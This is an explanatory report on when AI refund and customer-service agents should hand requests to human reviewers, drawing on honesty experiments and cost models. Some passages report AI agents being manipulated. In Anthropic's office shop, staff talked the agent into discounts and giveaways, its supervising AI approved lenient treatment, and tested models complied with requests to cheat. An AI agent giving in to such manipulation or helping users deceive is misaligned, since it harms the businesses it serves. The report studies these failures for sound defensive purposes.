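# Human Escalation in AI-Handled Transactions: Deterring Abuse Without Driving Away Ordinary Users

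## Handoffs from AI agents to people, and the abuse they are meant to stop

In customer service, an AI agent is software built on a language model that talks to customers and can carry out transactions, such as issuing refunds, applying discounts, cancelling bookings and placing orders. Companies that use these agents usually keep some people to back them up. A handoff, or escalation, happens when the agent passes a request to a person who can decide it. That person, whether a support worker or a supervisor, is the reviewer. The trigger is the condition that causes the handoff, such as a large amount, a high risk score or a customer asking for a human.

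PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported at the start of December that Amazon Web Services offers agents of this kind to any business that wants them. Once software can pay out money, some people will try to persuade it to pay them money they aren't owed. Sending doubtful requests to a person is the natural defense, but most people who ask for a refund are honest, and they end up waiting in the same queue. Christian Terwiesch, a professor of operations interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton, also points to the expense. He says current AI tools get about 80% of the way to good service, and that adding a human for the rest "is when it gets expensive."

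### One refund request, from message to money

Suppose a customer tells an online retailer that her $80 headphones arrived with one side dead and asks for a refund. The retailer's AI agent looks up the delivery date, the price, the card she used and any earlier claims on her account. It checks these against the refund policy, which might cover faults within 30 days and require a photograph. If the request fits, the agent instructs the retailer's systems to refund her card. Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, call this last step a backend write, meaning a change to the firm's own records. Until this step, a mistake by the agent affects only what it tells the customer, but here it can result in a wrong payment.

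Some requests are more complicated than they first appear. The customer may want an exchange if the headphones are in stock and a refund otherwise, or switch to a different card after the agent has proposed the refund, or turn out to have two orders for the same model. Chen and colleagues ran agents on simulated retail and airline requests, with a router that sent difficult sessions to a more careful procedure. The router more often detected problems that emerged midway, from a retrieved record or a change of mind, than problems visible in the first message. The careful procedure, which includes a second check just before the agent changes a record, made agents more reliable on the complicated retail requests. Its effect over the full set of tasks was mixed, which is a fair reason not to apply it to every request.

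Software does that second check. A handoff can bring in a person at the same point, or earlier, if the agent gets stuck before reaching a decision because the photograph will not upload or the order is missing. It can also happen after the agent refuses, when the customer asks to speak to somebody else.

### Four jobs for one queue

A handoff can handle what the agent cannot, check an action that goes beyond the agent's authority, discourage abuse, or give the customer someone to appeal to. Running all four through one queue with one set of rules is a problem because each has different requirements.

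Handoffs for repair should be quick and, ideally, rare. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the number of orders needing help from the crew has halved since January at Checkers & Rally's, a burger chain whose voice agent takes 1.1 million drive-thru orders a month. That is good news for repair, but a manager couldn't use the figure to measure abuse, because an agent that accepts every absurd order doesn't need help either.

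A check on the agent's authority can happen out of the customer's sight. If the agent proposes a refund outside the policy, a supervisor can approve or stop it, and the customer notices at most a pause. Firms have a legal reason to check before the agent makes a promise, which is harder to take back later. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invented.

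Deterrence, by contrast, requires a customer to know about human review before he decides whether to claim falsely that a parcel never came. A back-office review he doesn't know about may catch him, but it gives him no reason to hold back. If deterrence works, it is because he expects a person to look at his story. Experiments have found that people lie more readily to a machine than to a human being.

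In an appeal, the reviewer looks at the agent's refusals rather than the approvals examined in an authority check. Customers seem to want this. Appriss Retail (2026), which sells loss-prevention software to retailers, surveyed more than 1,000 consumers and found that 71% trusted human staff more than AI to approve a return, while 10% trusted AI outright. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that, starting on January 1, California will require businesses to try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back.

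A retailer that makes its staff hard to reach to deter false claimants also shuts out customers whom the agent wrongly refused, while easy access gives a fraudster whom the agent turned down a second try with a more lenient reviewer. Support workers rated on speed and customer satisfaction are good at fixing the agent's mistakes, but the same incentives make them likely to approve false claims. Suspicious reviewers are less likely to approve false claims but worse at helping honest customers. A customer with broken headphones may be in the queue only because her photograph would not upload, and she will dislike being questioned like a suspect.

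### Who abuses an agent, and why

Abuse here means trying to get money, goods or concessions one isn't entitled to, or trying to make the agent misbehave for amusement. An ordinary user is a customer with an honest request, whether or not the policy grants it. Someone who asks for a refund on day 40, when the refund period ended on day 30, is an ordinary user as long as they don't lie about the date.

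Opportunists are mostly honest people who exaggerate once, for example by claiming that a jacket with a loose thread arrived damaged. In a survey of 2,006 US shoppers for the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), 45% said bending the rules on a return is acceptable, particularly if the purchase disappointed them or they thought the retailer could absorb the loss. Among shoppers aged 18 to 30, about two-thirds said so. Opportunists don't plan ahead, so a small change in the situation might be enough to stop them.

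Repeat fraudsters plan ahead. They send back empty boxes or counterfeit goods, or tamper with the shipping label so that a parcel seems to have been returned when it has not. According to the National Retail Federation (2026), Happy Returns, a returns company owned by UPS, attributes nearly one in five of the fraudulent orders it has seen in 2026 to organized networks, which recruit and trade methods on social media. Repeat fraudsters treat a conversation with a reviewer as a routine part of the work. They can rehearse for it and try again the next day under another name.

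The third motive is fun. Some people want to see what the agent will agree to, and they are after a screenshot or video rather than a refund. Handing the conversation to an employee may end the game at once, although flustering the employee can also be part of the fun. The best-documented incidents are largely of this playful kind because fraudsters do not post their results where retailers can read them.

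### A drive-thru and an office shop

In 2025 a customer at a Taco Bell drive-thru ordered 18,000 cups of water from the chain's voice agent. Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell’s AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025) reports that the system processed the order, but BroBible's *Taco Bell Reconsidering A.I. In Drive-Thrus After Backlash And Viral Pranks* reports that the attempt failed and an employee took over. The agent was then running at more than 500 restaurants. Taco Bell told its franchise teams to monitor the agent closely and to have staff work alongside it at busy hours.

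Taco Bell kept expanding its voice agent, which was at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states by July 2026, according to *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026). In *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate* (Rogelberg, 2026), the chief legal officer of its parent company calls the effort "a learning process." Employees still step in often. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* cites mystery-shopper tests in which they intervened in 30% of orders at Taco Bell, 33% at Wendy's and 3% at Bojangles. QSR Magazine's 2026 figures, reported by PYMNTS, show the AI finishing only 40% of observed orders without help across Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, so the tests probably differed in date or in what they counted as an intervention. Neither set distinguishes between employees fixing a muddled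 order and stopping a prank.

The AI company Anthropic has published a much fuller record of customers trying to manipulate an agent. In 2025, with the evaluation company Andon Labs, it had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that they "immediately tried to get it to misbehave." Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but customers talked it into issuing discount codes, which others then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount if nearly all its customers were staff, it announced a plan to drop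 discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent, Claudius, better tools, and required it to hand financial decisions to another AI agent, the "CEO," for approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025). But the CEO approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the generosity had largely shifted to those. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and sharing its blind spots. Making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more than the CEO's supervision did.

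People kept several roles in the shop. Claudius could not pay suppliers, so a human had to confirm every purchase. Staff also sorted out its disputes with customers, and the project's overseers once had to take back control after an employee convinced it that a colleague named Mihir had been elected CEO. When Anthropic lent the setup to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, the agent gave away nearly all its stock within days. According to the journalist's account in To Vima, the stock included a PlayStation 5 that the agent had agreed to buy for "marketing purposes."

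Retailers can draw only limited conclusions from this shop, because its customers were testers who were free to cause trouble, Anthropic had added no special defenses against manipulation, and the models date from 2025. The shop is good evidence that persistent talk can get an agent to change its prices, but it doesn't show how often paying customers try. Anthropic's staff also grew bored eventually and pestered the agent less. A company that adds human review while this kind of fad is fading could easily credit the reviewers for a decline that was already under way.

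### How much abuse there is

The closest published figures are for returned goods, which differ somewhat from refund requests made to an AI agent. The most often repeated figure, that 9% of returns are fraudulent, comes from the retail federation's survey of 358 professionals at US merchants with revenue above $500 million, in August and September 2025. It is the average percentage reported by respondents who track such incidents, and nobody audited a sample of returns. It excludes "wardrobing" (wearing something and sending it back) and "bracketing" (ordering three sizes to keep one).

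The 9% estimate often appears alongside a loss of $76.5 billion a year, as in *AI takes on return fraud as holiday returns surge* (Knutsson, 2025). The dollar figure is almost certainly the same estimate rather than independent confirmation, because 9% of the federation's projected $849.9 billion in returns is $76.5 billion.

Using transaction data covering 250 million customer identifiers, Appriss Retail estimates that preventable loss from fraud and abuse came to 14.2% of the value of returned goods in 2025. Only 2 percentage points of that are fraud. The other 12 are "returns abuse," which *Study* (Russell, 2026) describes as excessive but legitimate returns. A customer who sends back a great deal within the rules costs the retailer money but claims nothing he isn't owed, so most of the 14.2% falls outside abuse as defined here. *ReBound Returns' analysis reveals £29m losses from retail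 returns fraud* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the returns firm ReBound found £29 million of potentially fraudulent returns over 11 months, some of which may not have been fraud. These firms all make money from returns or the losses they cause, so the larger numbers warrant some caution.

The federation's consumer survey gives higher figures, but they are shares of people rather than of returns. Among respondents, 18% admitted sending back an empty box in the past year, 20% a decoy item and 21% fewer items than they claimed. Shoppers return about five to eight online purchases a year, depending on age group, so if a fifth of them each tried a given trick once, it would turn up in roughly 3% of returns. A range of 2% to 9% seems defensible for outright false claims, though a retailer's own rate could lie outside it.

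### An invented retailer

As a fixed example, suppose a retailer's AI agent handles 10,000 refund requests in a ten-hour day, averaging $80 each. Suppose also that 2% of all requests are abusive. This share, called the base rate, is at the low end of the published figures and gives 200 abusive requests a day and 9,800 honest ones. An agent that paid every claim would pay out $800,000 a day, including $16,000 to abusers.

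Suppose the retailer now sends 500 randomly chosen requests to human reviewers. Its escalation rate, the share of all requests that go to a person, is 5%. About 10 of the 500 will be abusive. If the reviewers refuse 7 of those 10, their catch rate is 70%, but that rate covers only the abuse that reaches a reviewer. Of the day's 200 abusive requests, 193 still succeed.

Reviewers will also turn down some honest requests, which are called false refusals. Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy entitles every honest customer to a refund and that reviewers wrongly refuse 2% of them. They would then refuse about 10 of the 490 honest requests in the pile, more than the 7 abusers they stopped, even though they judged 98% of honest requests correctly.

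That ratio depends on the base rate and stays the same even if a person reviews every request, as the following figures for all 10,000 requests show.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive requests | 200 | 900 |
| Abusive requests refused (70%) | 140 | 630 |
| Honest requests refused (2%) | 196 | 182 |
| Share of refusals that hit honest customers | 58% | 22% |

Equally skilled reviewers look careless at one retailer and competent at the other. That is why the dispute over 2% or 9% matters in practice, and why a retailer would want to send its reviewers a set of cases with more abuse than a random sample.

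Deterrence instead reduces the number of abusers who try, here 200 a day. At $80 a claim, the 7 refusals from the random pile save $560 a day. If the prospect of dealing with a person persuaded 50 of the 200 abusers not to try, the retailer would save $4,000 a day without refusing anyone, provided that the prospect did not also keep honest customers away.

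## Why people cheat less when a person is on the other side

A customer tempted to lie about a refund may hold back because a reviewer could catch him, or because he doesn't want another person to think he's a liar. Economists call the wish to look honest a social image concern. It can restrain people even when nobody could prove they lied. If customers don't feel this concern with an AI agent, a retailer that replaces staff with software loses a protection against abuse that it never budgeted for.

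### Ten coin tosses nobody could check

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) provides the clearest evidence. It reports two experiments with 848 subjects from a participant pool at two Zurich universities. In the first, 468 of them tossed a coin ten times in private, usually at home, and reported the results. They earned 2 Swiss francs for each toss they reported as landing on the paying side, up to 20 francs (about $20).

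Only the way of reporting differed. Some people called the experimenter on Skype, with the video off, and read out "heads" or "tails" for each toss. Others typed the same words to the experimenter in a chat or entered them in an online form. Another group called an automated system that prompted them with recordings of the experimenters' voices. Everyone knew how they would report before tossing the coin, and the experimenters knew everyone's name. The experimenters also promised not to ask about the results, so callers didn't need a cover story.

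If one person reports eight paying tosses, nobody can tell whether she lied or got lucky. In a large group, though, honest reports should average 50%. Assume that nobody lies about a toss that already pays, and let *m* be the share of losing tosses that people report as winners. The share of tosses they report as winners, *p*, is then the half that really won plus the misreported part of the other half:

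*p* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2*p* − 1.

For instance, when the first wave of form users reported that 62% of their tosses were winners, they must have misreported about 24% of their losing tosses as wins. This cheating rate is a share of losing tosses rather than of people, so it would be the same whether a quarter of the group lied about every loss or everyone lied about a quarter of their losses.

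| How people reported | Tosses reported as winners | Cheating rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call to a person | 53.5% and 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Chat with a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Call to a recorded voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 62.0% and 61.3% | 23.4% |

People cheated about three times as much on the form as on a call to a person. Maréchal and colleagues repeated both conditions a year later with new subjects, and the results barely changed, so a fluke is unlikely. This is why the call and the form have two figures; the cheating rate pools both waves. The difference between calling a person and typing to one was small enough to be chance, so a retailer may not need telephone calls to get most of the effect. With the recorded voice, people could hear an experimenter speaking but still cheated almost as much as with the form.

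### What people hide from another person

People who reported to a person still cheated, but more discreetly. If everyone were honest, 5.5% would report eight or more winning tosses. In the groups that dealt with a person, 8.4% reported such a score, compared with 20.9% in the groups that dealt with a machine. Scores of six or seven are easier to believe, and people reported those more often than chance would predict whether they dealt with a person or a machine.

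The human audience thus discouraged brazen lies but not modest exaggerations. Something similar may happen with refunds. A customer who would falsely tell an AI agent that all six items in his order were missing might not try it on a person. But a customer whose jacket has a loose thread can call it "damaged" to a human reviewer without much fear of looking ridiculous.

To test whether social image explained the difference, Maréchal and colleagues asked 156 other people to imagine making both kinds of call. These people said they would feel much less of a human presence with the recorded voice and would care much less about the impression they made. Imagined feelings are weak evidence on their own, but the main experiment also counts against some rival explanations. If fear of getting caught explained the difference, cautious people should have reacted most strongly to a live person, and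 they didn't. Time pressure is also an unlikely explanation, because people felt equally little of it with a person and with a machine.

The experimenters welcomed and paid everyone, including those who used the form, so every cheater knew that a person was involved and had their name. Knowing this did not keep form users honest. This is important for human review because the deterrent seems to have been having to tell a person live, rather than knowing that a person was somewhere behind the system.

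The formula also assumes that nobody understates their winnings. If a few lucky, honest callers reported seven wins instead of nine to avoid looking like liars, the calls would appear more honest than they were. The data show no obvious sign of this, since high scores were still slightly more common than expected by chance, but they can't rule it out. A customer whose third parcel in a month really did arrive broken may be reluctant to tell a person for the same reason.

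### Likely cheaters choose the machine

In their second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues tested whether dishonest people would avoid reporting to a person if they could. All 380 subjects first reported ten coin tosses on an online form. They then tossed the coin ten more times and chose whether to report these results at a later session by calling the experimenter or by using the form again.

Participants split almost evenly between the call and the form, with 50.5% choosing the call. But they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional win they had reported in the first round. For each win above five, where cheating becomes a more likely explanation, the increase was about 6 points.

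Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could offer customers a choice of channels and aim audits at suspicious cases in which the customer avoided a person. They add that the usefulness of this signal depends on how well the choice predicts cheating, which may vary by setting.

The example of the invented retailer shows roughly how much a customer's choice of channel reveals about abuse. With a slope of 4 points per reported win, someone who reported nine wins would choose the form about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for someone who reported five. Suppose abusers and honest customers choose the AI agent over a person at those rates. Then 124 of the day's 200 abusers and 4,508 of the 9,800 honest customers choose the agent, and the share of abuse among them is 2.7% instead of 2%. About 13 of every 500 requests in this group would be abusive, compared with 10 of every 500 overall.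 Cheaters' real preference is probably somewhat stronger, because some people who reported nine wins were lucky. Even so, the choice of channel is a weak signal that might add a little to a risk score. It can't justify treating someone as a suspect, and people have many innocent reasons to avoid a call, including a stammer, a noisy office or a poor command of the language.

Choosing to deal with a person does not prove honesty either. The researchers invited a random quarter of the subjects to the later session, and 88 took part. Those who had chosen the call reported 59.7% wins, which implies a cheating rate of about 19%. Those who had chosen the form reported 65.9%, or about 32%. These groups are small, but some of the callers clearly cheated.

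A retailer also has to choose between identifying likely cheaters and deterring them. If customers can choose the AI agent, their choice is weak evidence of who might cheat, but those who do cheat never have to face a person. If the retailer sends doubtful claims to a human reviewer whichever channel the customer prefers, it keeps the deterrent but loses that evidence. Maréchal and colleagues also warn that a company offering an impersonal channel may attract dishonest customers.

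### Results that point the other way

The evidence is mixed. Biener and Waeber (2024), in *Would I lie to you?*, had people report a private random draw, which determined their pay, to either a chatbot or a human. Adding cues that the counterpart could think and act independently made people more honest with humans but had no effect with chatbots, which fits the Zurich results. Surprisingly, however, a standard online form produced as much honesty as a chat between two humans.

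In Zurich, form users had cheated about twice as much as people who chatted with the experimenter. That comparison had 86 people in each group and is statistically much weaker than the one between the form and the call, so the Zurich result may conflict less with Biener and Waeber's than it appears to. Two earlier studies that Maréchal and colleagues cite found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer. If Biener and Waeber are right about forms, people cheat more because of the chatbot rather than because no person is present. A retailer could then try, at little cost, asking for the essential facts of a claim on a plain form before the AI agent starts chatting.

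In all of these experiments, liars ran no risk of getting caught. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) introduced a real one. At a laboratory in Paderborn, 170 students each drew a card in private and reported its number, from 1 to 6. One randomly chosen student per session received €15 times the number they reported. The students didn't know that 95 of the 100 cards in the urn showed a 2, so the researchers could recognize almost any higher number as a lie.

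Before the winner got his money, an auditor might check his card. The chance of a check was 10% for each point reported, so 60% for a six. If the report was false, a further draw decided whether he was penalized, and a bigger lie made a penalty more likely. The penalty cut his payment to €7.50 times the true number. A student who held a 2 and reported a 6 had a 40% overall chance of a penalty. Even with the audit, lying would bring him an average of 0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60, compared with €30 for an honest report.

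The auditor was the experimenter for some students and a computer algorithm with the same odds for others. Some students read the full rules beforehand, while others learned only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check them and whether to reduce their payment.

| Auditor and rules | Students who lied | Students who reported a six | Average overstatement among liars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
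| Person, known rules | 48% | 13% | 2.3 points |
| Machine, known rules | 49% | 10% | 2.4 points |
| Person, undisclosed rules | 40% | 21% | 3.1 points |
| Machine, undisclosed rules | 58% | 47% | 3.7 points |

When people knew the rules, it made no difference whether a person or a machine did the checking. When the rules were undisclosed, people who lied to the machine told bigger lies than people who lied to a person, and most of them lied by the maximum amount. The differences in how many people lied could be due to chance. The gap in lie size between person and machine under undisclosed rules could also be partly due to chance, because it is based on groups of 17 and 22 liars. The evidence that hiding the machine's rules had an effect is much stronger.

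An AI agent that approves or refuses refunds without explaining why resembles the worst case in the table. The retailer could improve matters by telling customers what the agent checks, such as the photograph, the delivery scan and earlier claims on the account. The benefit is likely to be limited, because about half the students lied even when they knew the rules. Disclosure helps people estimate their chances of getting away with a false claim, so it will deter them only if those chances are low. Publishing an exact threshold would also help repeat fraudsters stay just below it.

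### Billing errors and lost luggage

Retail researchers have mostly asked people what they would do in an imagined situation. These situations resemble a refund claim more closely than coin-toss experiments do, but participants don't gain or lose anything by lying.

Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, asked 303 people to imagine leaving a shop and then finding they had been charged only $1.69 for a $16.90 item. On a seven-point scale, their intention to report the error averaged 5.6 with a human cashier, 5.0 with an AI checkout and 4.5 with an ordinary self-checkout machine. In a similar study about a restaurant bill, the figures were 5.0 for a waitress and 4.1 for an AI system. People expected to feel less guilty about not reporting a machine's mistake. They did not think the shop was any less likely to notice it, so fear of being caught doesn't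 explain the difference. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, also attributed the effect to guilt.

*No one is watching*, published by Espartel, Rohden and Araújo in July 2026, is the study closest to the work of a refund department. In its pilot, 94 people read about a traveler who had lost luggage worth £500 and could claim up to £1,500 without proof. They guessed that he would ask for £726 from a human employee and £807 from an AI. The exaggeration they expected was therefore about a third larger with the AI, at £307 instead of £226. In a later experiment with 128 people, a customer service chat had mistakenly given the participants an extra £200 off a laptop. They were more inclined to keep the money if a chatbot had made the mistake than if an employee called Alex had. Espartel and colleagues attribute this to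 people feeling less judged by the chatbot.

They then tried to restore the restraint, first with a warning. Some of the 241 participants were told that the company audited its discounts frequently and would identify any discrepancy, and the rest were told that it would never notice. The warning did not significantly narrow the gap between chatbot and employee overall. In a more elaborate statistical model, feeling less judged by the chatbot mattered most for people who cared little about being moral and thought they would get away with it, but that result only just reached statistical significance. The averages and spreads reported for this experiment are also impossible on the seven-point scale described, so the experiment is weak evidence.

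The other attempt was a psychological nudge. Before reading the laptop story, half of 196 participants wrote about a time when they worried that somebody was judging them. The exercise made them write about judgment, as intended, but they felt no more judged by the chatbot afterwards. Neither the exercise nor the type of agent made a significant difference to whether they chose to keep the £200 or report the mistake. A line in the chat window asking customers to be honest will probably achieve little for the same reason, since it reminds them of judgment without giving them anybody who could judge them.

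There is only weak evidence that making the machine seem more human would also reduce cheating. Giroux and colleagues found that people who regarded AI as more humanlike were more willing to report the billing error, but this explained less than 5% of the variation between people. In the Zurich study, a recording of a real human voice made no difference. I would give the Zurich result more weight because it involved real money rather than a questionnaire.

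Passing an AI agent off as a human employee might work better, but the retailer would be deceiving every customer to deter the few who cheat. Espartel and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues linking dishonesty to whether a company discloses that its agent is an AI. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that disclosure increased dishonesty.

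Sun and colleagues' own experiments suggest that selecting customers for review in a way that seems discriminatory could encourage cheating. Participants who imagined that a restaurant's AI agent had discriminated against them felt less guilty about cheating it and were more willing to do so. Sun and colleagues also describe earlier work in which customers who felt excluded from a service were more inclined to cheat human staff than AI agents. A customer who reaches a human reviewer only after an unexplained refusal may feel excluded in the same way.

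### When the customer sends a machine too

All of this assumes that customers speak for themselves. In 2025 Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied how people behave when they let an AI report for them. In one task, people earned money according to the die roll they reported. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), only about 5% were dishonest when they reported the number themselves, compared with 88% when they could give an AI a general goal somewhere between honesty and profit.

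People cheated more when they could give the AI a general goal, which let them profit from a lie without having to state it. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* reports that about half stayed honest when they instructed the AI through examples (supervised learning), but only 12% to 16% did when they set a general goal. People who had to spell out explicit rules also cheated less than those who set a goal, according to Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*.

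Most human helpers refused fully dishonest requests, even though they lost money by refusing, while the AI models usually complied. In Toulouse School of Economics' *What if using AI could make you more dishonest?*, co-author Jean-François Bonnefon says that telling a machine to cheat is psychologically easier than cheating oneself, and that machines lack the inhibitions that stop people. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, so current assistants may refuse more often, but the finding about human helpers doesn't depend on the model.

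A handoff to a reviewer may not embarrass a customer who tells his assistant to "get me as much back as you can," because the assistant writes to the reviewer and the customer sees only the refund. Köbis and colleagues didn't test this situation, but it lacks the live contact that kept people honest in Zurich. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tools to Proxy Executors*, have designed experiments on a related problem, shoppers who use AI to fabricate pictures of damage. For a doubtful claim, a retailer could ask the customer himself to confirm the main facts to the reviewer. The retailer would need to make exceptions for people who rely on an assistant because of a disability or a language barrier.

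### From coin tosses to refund claims

Maréchal and colleagues cite studies in which people who cheated on coin-toss tasks were also more likely to dodge fares, skip work or water down the milk they sold. This supports the task as a measure of dishonesty, but it doesn't show that a human listener would have stopped any of those people. For evidence of that effect, they cite a study in which bank customers defaulted on loans less often after a personal call from their bank agent than after only a letter. The study was observational, and a call differs from a letter in ways other than human contact.

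A customer claiming a refund also has to explain what happened. The Zurich callers knew that nobody would question them, whereas a reviewer can ask when the parcel came and what the box looked like. That should make lying to a reviewer harder for an amateur. Repeat fraudsters, however, rehearse their answers, and there is little reason to think they care what a support worker thinks of them. A recording from 2014 could only prompt people for their results, but today's AI agents can hold a conversation, and some customers may come to feel judged by them.

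The size of the effect depends mainly on how likely a false claim is to reach a person. In the earlier example, the prospect of human review deterred 50 of the retailer's 200 daily abusers. Suppose half of the 200 are opportunists who behave like the Zurich subjects, and the other half are fraudsters whom human review doesn't deter. The cheating rate was about two-thirds lower on a call than on a form, so if every claim went through a person, roughly 68 of the 100 opportunists would hold back.

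But the retailer sends only 5% of requests to reviewers. If opportunists react in proportion to that chance, human review deters three or four of them and saves about $270 a day. To deter 50 a day, a false claim would need about a 74% chance of reaching a person. People may overreact to a small risk of embarrassment, in which case review would deter more of them. Otherwise, the retailer has to select requests for review accurately enough that false claims reach a person far more often than honest ones.

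### Announcing that a person will review

None of these experiments tested a notice about human review on real refund claims, but they suggest when to show one. The Zurich subjects knew how they would report before they tossed the coin, so nobody had to take back a lie. A retailer can do the same by mentioning the reviewer before the AI agent asks what went wrong. If the notice appears only after a customer has falsely claimed that a parcel never came, he has to stick to the lie or admit it. Letting him correct the details without comment makes it easier for him to drop the lie, and also helps honest customers who typed the wrong date.

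The notice should make clear that the customer may have to speak or write to somebody. "Our staff monitor refund requests" describes a distant human presence, like that of the experimenters behind the online form, which didn't stop people from cheating. "A member of our team may contact you about this request" is closer to the call, and it is neutral enough for an honest customer to read as an offer of help. Showing it to everyone keeps customers from feeling singled out. But if the notice suggests a long wait, the hassle will drive people away, including honest customers.

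The notice about human review also has to be true. Suppose the retailer says that a person reviews every request, but reviewers see only 500 of 10,000. A refund that arrives in thirty seconds shows even a first-time customer that nobody reviewed the request. A repeat fraudster who files ten claims has a 60% chance of never meeting a reviewer, and he can tell others how it went. The people with the most to gain from cheating would therefore be among the first to stop believing the notice, while cautious honest customers might keep worrying about it. The retailer could instead say "We review some requests in person," which is a weaker threat but one it can consistently carry out.

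## Deciding which transactions go to a person

The invented retailer reviewed 500 requests at random and stopped only 7 of the day's 200 abusers. To choose better, it has to estimate what having a person review a particular request would save and what it would cost.

### The rule for a single request

Suppose the AI agent is about to pay a refund of *V* dollars, and the retailer estimates a probability *p* that the claim is abusive. Reviewers refuse a share *d* (their catch rate) of the abusive requests they see, so sending the request to a reviewer saves *p·d·V* on average.

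The reviewer's time costs *k*, whoever the customer is. If the customer is honest, which has probability 1 − *p*, she also has to wait, and the delay costs the retailer *w* in goodwill. She also faces a false refusal with probability *f*, which costs *H* in complaints and lost orders. The handoff pays for itself when

*p·d·V* > *k* + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *f·H*).

Solving for *p* gives the chance of abuse above which a handoff is worthwhile:

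*p* > (*k* + *w* + *f·H*) / (*d·V* + *w* + *f·H*).

For the invented retailer, let *d* = 0.7, *k* = $5, *w* = $2, *f* = 0.05 and *H* = $60. The value of *f* is higher than the 2% false refusal rate in the random pile because reviewers who expect abuse are likely to refuse more readily. Reviewing an honest customer then adds $2 + 0.05 × $60 = $5 to the reviewer's cost of $5. For an $80 refund, the condition becomes 56*p* > 5 + 5(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 10/61, or about 16%. For a $400 refund, *p* must exceed 10/285, or about 3.5%.

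| Refund | Chance of abuse above which a handoff pays |
| --- | --- |
| $20 | 53% |
| $80 | 16% |
| $150 | 9% |
| $400 | 3.5% |
| $700 | 2% |

If the retailer knows only the 2% base rate, an $80 request falls far short of 16%. At these prices, the 500 random reviews a day in the earlier example save $560 and cost about $4,950.

The threshold depends heavily on what share of abuse the reviewers catch. If they caught 35% instead of 70%, an $80 refund would need a 30% chance of abuse to justify a handoff. *k* and *w* rise when the queue is long, so a busy retailer should hand off fewer requests. The rule counts only the money at stake in one request, leaving out deterrence and anything the retailer learns from the review.

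In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an item, given the cost of an error and the cost of declining. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites his work among the foundations of research on machine confidence. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. Under its rule, an agent should escalate when a review costs less than the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of that error.

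For the retailer's $80 refund, that simpler rule would justify a handoff at a 6% chance of abuse. Accounting for reviewers' mistakes and the burden on honest customers raises the threshold to 16%. Research on "learning to defer," such as a 2018 paper by David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, accounts for the reviewer's mistakes by training software to hand over the cases a human expert is likely to handle better. These aren't always the cases that are hardest for the software.

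### Estimating the chance of abuse

In practice, *p* comes from a risk score, a statistical estimate based on factors such as account age, earlier claims and the delivery record. Suppose the retailer receives 450 requests a day with a score of at least 16%, and 90 of them are abusive. Reviewing all 450 saves 90 × $56 = $5,040. It costs $2,250 in reviewers' time and $1,800 in delays and false refusals for the 360 honest customers, so the retailer gains about $990 a day.

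Selection also strengthens the deterrent, because a false claim now has a 45% chance of reaching a person, compared with less than 4% for an honest one. If opportunists respond in proportion, as in the earlier calculation, about 30 of the 100 would be deterred instead of three or four. Reviewers would then have fewer false claims to catch, so the benefits of catching and deterring them can't just be added together.

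A retailer that has just introduced an AI agent is unlikely to have a score this good. It will need triggers, which are cruder but work from the first day. Some triggers indicate that *p* or *V* is high, while others indicate that the agent can't finish the job.

### Fixed amount caps

With an amount cap, the agent pays refunds up to a limit and passes larger ones to a person. The retailer can enforce the cap in ordinary software outside the language model, so no customer can talk the agent past it. The single-request rule produces such a cap when the retailer knows only the size of a request and the base rate. The cap should be about $700 at a base rate of 2% and about $150 at 9%.

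A cap depends only on the amount, so the buyer of a $900 sofa has to wait however good her record is, while someone who falsely claims $80 every week never reaches a reviewer. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how agents pick up bad habits from memory, includes an agent that proposes approving all disputes under 15 to 20 yuan (about $2 to $3) without investigation. The paper classes this policy as a risk because it can encourage abuse. Under the single-request rule, approving a $3 claim is correct, and the policy causes problems only when customers learn about it and change their behavior.

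Someone planning a false claim will keep it below the cap. If the cap is $150 and reviewers refuse 70% of false claims, a false claim for $400 brings in $120 on average, while one for $149 brings in $149 every time. They can also split a large claim into several small ones.

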